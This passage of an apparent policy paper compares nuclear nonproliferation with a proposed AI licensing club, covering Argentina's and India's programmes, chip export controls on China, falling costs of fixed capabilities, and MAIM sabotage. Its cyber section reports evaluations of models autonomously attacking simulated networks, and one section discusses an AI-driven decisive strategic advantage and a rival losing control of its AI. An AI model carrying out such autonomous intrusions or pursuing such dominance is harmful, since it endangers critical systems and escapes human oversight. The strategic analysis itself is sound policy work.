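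Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state can now get the basic centrifuge despite controls of this kind. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries got centrifuges with technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could now match. The design had stayed the same since the 1960s, while ordinary manufacturing had improved enough to produce it. American officials had some warning of this, because a Union Carbide study for the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that a small secret plant would be "not too difficult" to build. The National Security Archive made the study public in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

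The states that worried governments most had foreign help, however. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Union Carbide had also concluded that a less developed country would need foreign help if it was in a hurry. A state that feared its neighbours would usually rather smuggle parts than spend a decade learning to make them, so tighter controls could delay it by years even if they could not stop it. Kemp himself would keep the controls because they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other ways to make bomb material.

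If dozens of states could have built a $20 million plant and hardly any made weapons, the cost of building can't explain their restraint. Either they saw little to gain from a bomb or they feared the penalties. Kemp notes that most countries with centrifuges stopped short of weapons, which he attributes to norms and to their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation. An AI regime that held states back mainly by withholding inputs would therefore rely on a method that the nuclear regime relied on for only part of its history.

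### Two programmes that followed a refusal

After the United States declined to supply them, Argentina and India each started a programme and built at home what they had been refused, as the provocation view predicts.

On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the retired admiral who headed Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that his country had enriched uranium in a secret pilot plant. He called the work a legitimate reaction to the Carter administration's decision to stop supplying enriched uranium for five small Argentine research reactors. The supply had ended in 1978, mainly because Argentina would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. This looks like a clear case of provocation, since Argentina had a working plant five years after the cut-off.

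American intelligence analysts were less convinced. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) noted that Argentina had long made clear it wanted a complete fuel cycle outside international safeguards. The agency thought nuclear officials had timed the announcement to press the incoming civilian government, which took office three weeks later, to keep funding them. The cut-off probably sped up a programme that the nuclear establishment already wanted and gave it a respectable justification. Castro Madero's remarks also indicated that Argentina had imported some of the equipment, so the achievement was less national than it claimed.

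Argentina's Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant was never much use for producing fuel. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* gives its original capacity as 20,000 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year, while a large power reactor needs more than 100,000. Making enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb takes only about 5,000, so the plant could still alarm neighbouring countries. Some military and nuclear officials in Brazil and Chile cited it as a reason for unsafeguarded research of their own. The plant used gaseous diffusion long after better methods existed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina halts operations of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment facility* (2018) reports that the government reopened it in 2015 and suspended operations three years later.

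Exclusion explains more of India's case, which involves computers. In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting, and the United States refused because such machines also had military uses. The Indian government responded by founding the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988. According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the centre delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work, or roughly 100 people for three years. India would have had much less reason to build its own supercomputer if the United States had sold it one.

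C-DAC did not have to make the hardest parts, though. The PARAM 8000 ran on processors from the British company Inmos. Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* describes later models built around chips from the American companies Sun and IBM, and a communications processor that C-DAC designed and had made abroad. The United States had withheld the finished machine, but the components were still for sale on the world market. India still did not catch up. India Environment Portal's *Giga hit or mega flop?* notes that American computers could run ten times as fast as the later PARAM 10000. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought the American policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine, which was worse than a Cray.

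Refusing to sell to a state can thus prompt it to start its own programme and still leave it behind. For AI, the closest parallel to PARAM would be a ban on selling complete data centres but not the chips inside them. Actual chip controls go much deeper into the supply chain.

### The inputs to AI

A club could withhold chips more easily than any other input, because so few companies make them. Belfield proposes a registry of who owns the most advanced chips, and says reports from just six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; TSMC of Taiwan, which makes them; and four large American buyers. High profits have tempted competitors for years, yet the near-monopolies have survived, which suggests the barriers to entry are real.

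The machines that make chips come from even fewer places. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists three main suppliers of chip-design software and a handful of companies that can make cutting-edge chips.

Electricity is harder to withhold because states generate their own, but a frontier project needs so much that the project is hard to hide. Belfield describes a training run that might be possible by 2030 and would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Frontier AI today is much closer in size and visibility to the Oak Ridge plant than to a centrifuge hall in a cafeteria.

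Researchers, data and methods are hard to withhold. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could help advance the frontier, and they can change jobs and countries. Much training data comes from the public web, and many methods have already been published. New methods often take little equipment to develop. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. No known technique could reliably find every cluster that small.

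A club could try to ban the research itself. Scher guesses that criminalizing it would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. The estimate assumes that governments want to enforce the ban, but an excluded state determined to build frontier AI would protect its researchers instead.

| Input | Suppliers | Visibility | Time to a substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
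| Fissile material | No open market | Low for uranium from a small centrifuge plant | Years, since a state must make its own |
| Enrichment plants | 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use item | High for diffusion, low for centrifuges | About five years in Argentina |
| Weapons expertise | No open market, some smuggling | Low | Years, and some states fail |
| AI chips | A few designers, mostly one manufacturer | High in frontier quantities, low in small ones | China still lags by three to four years |
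| Chip-making machines | One for the most advanced lithography | High | Probably after 2030 for China |
| Electricity | Mostly domestic | High at frontier scale | Years, for new power stations |
| Data | Mostly public, with some private collections | Low | Short for web text, longer for specialised data |
| Researchers | Tens of thousands of people | Low | Months to hire, years to train |
| Published methods | Anyone who can read the papers | Almost none | None needed |

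The claim that AI's inputs are diffuse is therefore true of ideas and people but false of chips. A frontier model needs all of these inputs, so a club that controls one indispensable input can raise the cost of the whole project. But the chips that train models also run them, so withholding chips worsens a state's best alternative (A) as well as raising its cost (C). Part of the added cost therefore only offsets the extra incentive to develop a rival that the denial creates.

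### China under chip controls

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which make critical chipmaking machines, added their own restrictions in 2023. These controls are the best evidence so far of what happens when suppliers withhold the inputs to AI from a state that badly wants them.

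Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Before the controls, companies like these bought mostly from Nvidia.

Huawei remains far behind in computing power, however. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. That would give Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power, and Epoch's most extreme assumptions raise the figure only to 6%. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, reached similar figures earlier: 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027,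 even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

Much of Huawei's output so far has also depended on gaps in the controls. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of the chips Huawei will make in 2026, a third of the total, rely on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year, and the main constraint will then be high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

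That forecast combines two gaps that are moving in opposite directions. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory falls from 73 times to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory rises from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a gap in total computing power of about 99 times. China could largely solve its memory problem and still fall far short because its processors had not kept pace.

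Forecasts that look at processors alone are more hopeful for China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If all of that went to Huawei's AI chips, it could yield tens of millions of processor dies a year. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each of Huawei's main chips contains two. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips, which is well below Epoch's estimate.

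Chip quality also depends on the task. By Epoch's figures, Huawei's most powerful chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. But Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Chinese chips are becoming serious competitors for running models, though not yet for training them. Huawei partly makes up the difference by linking more chips together. One of its systems connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but it needs more electricity and equipment.

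Chinese models lag less than these figures would suggest. The estimates cited earlier put them six to seven months behind American ones, although American developers have about sixteen times as much computing power. Chinese companies still use American chips that they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rent abroad, and they train their models on the outputs of leading ones. They have also become good at using less computing power, as DeepSeek's release of January 2025 showed.

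### What the controls added to Chinese ambitions

American pressure does not account for all of China's chip effort. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a year later its "Made in China 2025" plan made reducing dependence on foreign chips a goal of industrial policy. In 2017 the government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Huawei unveiled its AI chips. By July 2022, three months before the American export controls, analysts had taken apart a chip that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. The Council on Foreign Relations considers SMIC still stuck at that generation.

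Earlier American actions complicate this timeline. The United States briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so a defender of the provocation view can fairly say that Chinese leaders had seen exclusion coming for years. But the 2014 fund and the broad goal of self-sufficiency came before all of these measures.

Later spending gives a rough idea of how much the 2022 controls added to China's investment in chips. China's second chip fund, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, and the third, in 2024, had 344 billion. If the fund had grown by the same proportion as it did between the first and second rounds, the third would have had about 300 billion. On that crude estimate, the controls account for roughly an extra 15%. The figure could easily be too low, since American pressure may already have enlarged the second fund,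 and it excludes spending by local governments and private companies.

The export controls most clearly changed who bought Chinese chips. Before 2022, Alibaba and its rivals had little reason to accept a slower chip with immature software when they could buy from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei customers that subsidies had failed to attract. Beijing has since reinforced the effect by discouraging purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allows.

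Econometric work on how controls affect innovation has the same selection problem as studies of the NPT. Washington restricts firms that are already advancing, so if they later file more patents than other firms, they might have done so without the controls. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used American and Chinese patents to measure how far the two countries' technology had separated. Greater separation was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and valuations for firms there. Their data mostly predate the 2022 controls, and separation has causes other than export bans. Still, the pattern fits the rule for building when provocation and denial work together, so that firms try harder but get less for it.

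A 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that after Washington restricted a Chinese customer, its American suppliers became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers in general, including unrestricted ones. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value and did not replace the lost business at home or in friendly countries. Export controls can therefore make firms they don't name feel shut out too. Companies in the restricting country also lose money, which gives them a reason to lobby for weaker controls.

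China is also a poor guide to how most excluded states would fare, because it had a chip manufacturer, a memory industry, a vast home market and large stocks of American chips before the rules took effect. A country with none of these would have to smuggle or stockpile chips, which would soon become outdated. The controls stopped China from matching American computing power but not from building strong models. They would raise the cost of building such models much more for almost any other country.

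### Cheaper old capabilities and a more expensive frontier

Whether denial becomes more or less effective over time depends on whether the club wants to keep excluded states away from the frontier or from a fixed capability, such as the level at which a model could help someone design a dangerous virus. The cost of reaching the frontier and the cost of reaching a fixed capability are moving in opposite directions.

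Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only better algorithms and excludes any fall in chip prices. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated the same year that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The costs below apply these rates to a model that costs $100 million to train today. The numbers of states that could afford each cost are invented.

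| Years from now | Cost of today's capability | States able to afford it | Cost of the frontier | States able to afford it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | 15 | $100 million | 15 |
| 1 | $35 million | 25 | $240 million | 10 |
| 2 | $12.5 million | 40 | $576 million | 6 |
| 3 | $4.4 million | 60 | $1.4 billion | 3 |

A higher price for computing power only postpones a fixed capability. If denial makes it k times as expensive, better algorithms cancel the increase after

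8 × log₂(k) months

Epoch estimates that an Nvidia chip offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as a Huawei chip, though the two offer about the same data-transfer speed per dollar. The gap in arithmetic sets China back 14 months. Each doubling of the gap adds about eight months, so a sixteenfold gap would set China back only 32 months, and the club would have to widen the gap to 256-fold to double that delay.

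The 32-month figure assumes that the excluded state's computing power stays the same. If that grows too, the state catches up with today's leader sooner. Belfield thinks training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, or nearly fourfold a year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, growing at that pace and using equally good algorithms, would match today's leader in about 14 months. IFP used its own method and calculated a similar American lead of 13 months. Leaks that let an excluded state keep adding computing power therefore damage a regime much more than the old chips already in that state's data centres.

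The calculation probably understates the difficulty for small developers. Scher points out that several of the most important algorithmic advances bring larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Ideas that work in a small experiment also often fail at scale. A club whose members stopped publishing their methods would slow outsiders further, but none of this would make old capabilities more expensive again.

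The frontier is different because the leaders benefit from the same improvements in algorithms and also spend more each year. An excluded state that always has a sixteenth of their computing power stays behind indefinitely. Nuclear suppliers never had this advantage, because a state had to meet the cost of enrichment only once and could take as long as it liked.

A regime that limits computing power has to choose between tracking the frontier and containing a fixed danger. Several governments decided that training runs of 10^26 operations deserve extra scrutiny, and Belfield says they intend to raise that figure so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. A club worried about a fixed danger would instead have to lower its limit, by half every eight months if Ho and colleagues' estimate holds. After four years the limit would be about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s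 could perform in about six weeks. Inspectors would then have to look for ordinary data centres, whereas at first they only had to watch a few enormous ones.

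## Whether other states' AI is a weaker threat than their bombs

Withholding chips makes frontier AI harder to build, but a state that fears for its survival may sacrifice almost anything to build it, as Pakistan did for its bomb. Sagan's security model centres on fear of a rival, and the statistical studies also linked nuclear programmes to outside threats. If other countries' AI frightens governments less than other countries' bombs do, excluded states have less reason to build their own.

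### Why a rival's bomb makes a state want one

A rival's bomb threatens a state's survival because a few warheads can destroy its largest cities. The state has little defence against them. In the 1980s the United States spent heavily on a system to intercept Soviet missiles but never got one that worked reliably. A state therefore has to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, either with its own bomb or an ally's.

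The earlier formula for the value of owning a system included its military value, m. For a state that only wants to be safe from a rival,

m = (w − d)H

where H is the harm it fears, d is the share of that harm it can avert without a weapon of its own, and w is the share it could avert with one. Against a nuclear rival, H is enormous and w is high, since even a small arsenal can deter a large one. Without an ally, d is close to zero. An ally's guarantee reduces the demand for a bomb by raising d.

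Another state's AI might do less harm than its bombs, ordinary defences might work better against it, and it might protect its owner less. North Korea's few dozen warheads help to deter the United States, which has thousands, because each one could destroy a city no matter how many the other side has. The value of a second-rate AI system in a conflict depends instead on how good the rival's system is.

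### The case that AI threatens less

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone at once what the atomic bomb could do. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, even very powerful AI probably would not have such a sudden effect. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and the countries that put them to best use gained the most. An army with a better model still has to buy equipment, retrain its officers and change its plans. Its rivals would therefore have some time to respond, and could begin with cheaper measures than a frontier programme.

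Nuclear weapons also still protect the states that have them. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its submarines and mobile launchers at about the same time, or shoot down the missiles fired by those that survived. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would have only a 36% chance of destroying them all, and missiles from a single surviving launcher could kill millions of people.

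The chances might not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection could expose every launcher at once. AI might, for instance, detect the tiny temperature changes a submarine leaves in the water. The West Point essay argues in response that AI will help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. Underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and faked images could contaminate an enemy's satellite data. The essay predicts that any lead will be short and hard to measure, which should make a cautious government reluctant to risk its cities by relying on one.

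Nuclear forces change slowly, though. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American missile submarines. Work on the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, an opponent could find weaknesses faster than a navy can replace its ships. Decoys and software take less time to change than ships, so a nuclear power would probably face some dangerous years before it lost its deterrent for good.

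If the bomb remains the best protection against other countries' AI, a frightened state may want a bomb more than frontier AI. A bomb would also be much cheaper, given Kemp's estimate of $20 million for a small centrifuge plant. Shutting states out of AI could then increase nuclear proliferation without prompting any new AI programmes. States that already have the bomb might rely on it in riskier ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

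### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some strategists think AI could give one state what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. The best-known version of the argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang.

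Their argument starts with AI that can do AI research. Suppose one system works as well as a world-class researcher at 100 times human speed, and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if this makes overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its owner could use it to invent weapons nobody else has.

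Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat nuclear deterrence, by making submarines detectable or by stopping every missile. A rival's subnuclear dominance would be worst for states without a bomb or a nuclear-armed ally, but a rival's strategic monopoly would leave nuclear powers almost as helpless as everyone else.

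Each stage of this argument could fail. Research might not speed up as much as expected, and a missile shield needs factories and tests however quickly AI designs it. Rivals would also improve their defences in the meantime. But governments may act without proof. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the threat could increasingly worry security officials even if nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible.

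Even if the argument is right, it gives most excluded states little reason to build. If progress ran ten times faster, a developer six months behind would be five years behind at today's pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. A state two years behind would then get almost no protection from its own system, so w would fall just as H rose. Under this argument, only states or coalitions that could nearly catch up have a strong reason to build, and they would need to start before the acceleration begins.

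Building its own frontier AI also would not protect a state if a rival lost control of its AI, because a second project would only add another chance of an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a rival that loses control as threatening to other states as one that keeps it, and they expect threatened states to sabotage the rival's project in either case.

### What AI can already do in a cyberattack

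Cyberattack is the military use of AI with the best public measurements. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI tested Anthropic's model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level problems that no model could solve before April 2025.

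A month later, a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February, the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

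These tests were easier than attacking a real government. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, the model started with access to them, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems.

OpenAI has stronger evidence on that point. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

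In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

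The security company Irregular also tested Astra and got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra is clearly dangerous against ordinary systems, but its record against the best-defended ones depends on who tested it and how.

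None of this comes close to the harm a nuclear weapon can do. A state can usually repair a hacked network, although some damage lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches many digital thermostats on and off to create power surges, burning out transformers that can take years to replace. A long national blackout could kill many people, but the state would still exist and could retaliate.

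Unlike a warhead, the same capability also helps defenders. After the tests, Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI passed its findings to the organisations that maintain the software. When these maintainers fix a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in excluded states. Power grids and water systems benefit less, because their operators may leave old software unpatched for years. A state with ageing infrastructure and few engineers is therefore more exposed than other states equally far behind in AI.

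Excluded states would also face attackers who have no licence. Leading open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and AISI found that their safeguards barely slowed its tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at the 32-step attack at about $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model at such tasks, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. An excluded government could use these models to search its own networks for flaws, for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to train one. Open models therefore increase the harm such a government has to fear, but they also let it prevent a larger share of that harm without building its own.

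### What could replace an ally's guarantee

A nuclear-armed ally's promise to retaliate still covers an AI attack that threatens a country's survival. The promise is less convincing for smaller attacks, because few people would believe that an ally would fire nuclear missiles over a burnt-out power grid. AI may also make attacks harder to trace, and an ally can't retaliate without knowing who was responsible.

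Against smaller attacks, an ally could share defensive tools. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A licensed state could arrange similar access for its allies' security agencies. This would be more credible than a nuclear guarantee in one respect, because the licensed state wouldn't have to risk its own cities. The protected state could also test the tools before a crisis, and any flaws it had fixed would stay fixed if the licensed state later withdrew its help.

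But a tool that finds flaws in a state's own network can also find them in a neighbour's, so the supplier would want to limit access to it. The supplier's intelligence agencies might also prefer to keep some flaws secret for their own use. Better patches limit the damage from an attack but don't punish the attacker, who can easily keep trying. Defensive tools could replace part of an ally's protection against cyberattack, but very little of its protection against drones or missiles.

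Governments have so far shared knowledge more than protection. AISI agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on testing methods, issued a joint statement with Germany in June, and tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with an American agency in July. Partners can learn from such work what attackers may soon be able to do, but it doesn't oblige anyone to defend them.

A licensed state could also reassure outsiders by limiting what it does with AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that would enforce agreed limits on how their owners use them. It distinguishes a promise that AI won't significantly change the balance of power among major states from a promise that it won't threaten other states' sovereignty, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leading state could accept the sovereignty promise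 more easily, since it could keep its lead. An excluded state could rely on either promise only to the extent that it could check the chips.

### Whether sabotage would deter outsiders

Fear of other countries' AI may also stop states from building. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to gain a monopoly through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project. They could start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it open to insiders and hackers.

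MAIM is mainly about the United States and China, each of which could answer an attack on its own projects. An excluded state would usually face a one-sided version, in which the licensed states could sabotage its project and it could do little in return. In the rule for building, sabotage can act as a penalty or as an increase in cost. If each attempt has a chance q of being ruined and the state must then start again from nothing, the expected cost of one success is

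C / (1 − q)

A project that costs $50 billion would cost $100 billion on average if attackers ruined half of all attempts, and $250 billion if they ruined four-fifths.

The threat of sabotage is most believable against weak adversaries, which are also the states least able to build frontier AI. It is hard to imagine Washington bombing a data centre in Japan or Germany. A state could also stay below the level that would invite an attack, because Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare data centres that only run everyday services. Sabotage might therefore keep outsiders away from the frontier while leaving them free to build up latency.

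*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage would probably slow AI without stopping it permanently. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that states must be able to see one another's projects as well as damage them. Both are easier while training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher think the risk of war would be high in a world that relies on sabotage.

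An attack can also make a state more determined. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Sabotaging an AI project could have the same effect, although the project that replaced it would be harder to hide than Iraq's laboratories if it still needed a huge data centre.

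A powerful outsider could itself use sabotage. If a licensing club excluded Russia, for instance, Moscow might find it easier to threaten the club's data centres than to match them. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that states might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival's AI from threatening their sovereignty. The number of rival AI programmes would then stay low, but the club would still have made the world more dangerous.

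### How the threat changes as AI improves

The figures below are invented, and they apply the formula for m to AI at different levels of capability.

| What the state fears | H | d | w | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear rival, with no ally | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 80 |
| A nuclear rival, with an ally's guarantee | 100 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 20 |
| AI at about today's level | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4 |
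| AI that can cripple a country's infrastructure | 60 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 24 |
| Decisive AI, when the state would lag far behind | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Decisive AI, when the state could nearly draw level | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 70 |

With AI at about today's level, states have a much weaker security motive to build their own than they had with nuclear weapons. That motive grows as AI becomes able to do lasting damage, and could exceed the motive an ally of a nuclear power has to build a bomb because a rival has one. If AI became decisive, the motive would weaken again for states with no hope of keeping up and become very strong for the few that could hope to. Governments would have to decide whether to build years before they knew which of these situations they were in, so some might build in response to a threat that never came.

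Military budgets suggest that the motive is already growing. Bego (2026), in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure...*, finds that more countries are looking for trusted suppliers and strengthening their own AI industries because they feel vulnerable. Defence spending is at a level not seen since the early Cold War, and Bego expects some of the money to help smaller countries' AI companies grow. But much of this fear is about dependence on foreign suppliers, which a government can reduce without trying to reach the frontier.

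An exclusive regime would also change how much each state had to fear. Like the NPT, it could reassure a state by keeping its neighbours out. If only the United States and China had licences, Argentina and Brazil would have little new reason to worry about each other. States with a licensed rival would be worse off, especially if they had neither a bomb nor an ally. Vietnam, which has a long history of conflict with China and no military alliance, would be among the most exposed, but it could hardly afford a frontier programme.

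Most of the countries with more money and expertise have some other protection. Japan and South Korea have an American guarantee, and would probably consider building if they stopped trusting it. India has a bomb but no ally committed to its defence, and it would face a licensed China across a disputed border. It also has a large software industry and a long-standing objection to treaties that put it in a lower tier. Few states outside such a regime would have as strong a combination of motive and means, and India's nuclear arsenal would give it some protection while it tried to catch up.

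## Prestige, national control and the cut-off of June 2026

Even if no rival threatens it, a government may want its own frontier AI, either for the prestige of a national model or because it fears depending on a foreign supplier that can cut it off. Politicians tend to call both motives sovereignty, but a licensing club would have to address them differently. A reliable promise of access reduces the fear of a cut-off, but it does little for a government that wants to be seen building its own models.

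The rule for building shows the difference if B, the value of owning a system, has two parts: V for what the system does and P for the standing it brings. The state then builds when

V + P − A > C + qS

The best alternative, A, still depends on r, the chance that licensed access lasts. In the invented figures below, V is 100, access is worth 90 while it lasts, the fallback is worth 60, and building costs 30, including expected penalties.

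| State | P | r | Gain from building | Builds? | Gain if access were certain | Builds then? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has neither motive | 0 | 0.9 | 13 | No | 10 | No |
| Wants standing | 25 | 0.9 | 38 | Yes | 35 | Yes |
| Fears a cut-off | 0 | 0.2 | 34 | Yes | 10 | No |

P can also be negative. If other governments came to regard a national frontier programme as disreputable, a state that cared about its standing would have a reason not to start one. That is roughly what happened with nuclear weapons.

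### Rank and the bomb

Britain built its bomb for both prestige and national control. In August 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the sharing of nuclear information with Britain, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs. That October the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues worried about the expense that Britain had to have the bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". He had just had an unpleasant conversation with his American counterpart and did not want any successor to be spoken to in that way. A small group of ministers secretly approved the weapon in January 1947, and Britain tested it in 1952.

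The McMahon Act probably hastened Britain's programme more than it caused it, because ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945. The Act also came two decades before the NPT, so it doesn't change the estimate of what the treaty provoked. But Britain's later history shows that excluded states have a reason to build even if they never use the result, because building can win back their access. In 1958, once Britain had shown that it could make a hydrogen bomb without help, the United States resumed cooperation, and it later sold Britain the missiles that carry British warheads.

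France was more open about seeking status. After its first test in February 1960, President de Gaulle announced that France had been stronger and prouder since that morning. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which helped make the bomb look like a sign of great-power status. The overlap is partly a coincidence, since the permanent seats date from 1945, when only the United States had a bomb. Germany and Japan have since become leading powers without nuclear weapons.

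The norm against acquiring the bomb took about a quarter of a century to become strong enough to help persuade Ukraine to give up nuclear weapons, and some never accepted it, as India's complaint of "nuclear apartheid" shows. Still, a government that starts a nuclear weapons programme today has to hide it or justify it.

### National models as something to advertise

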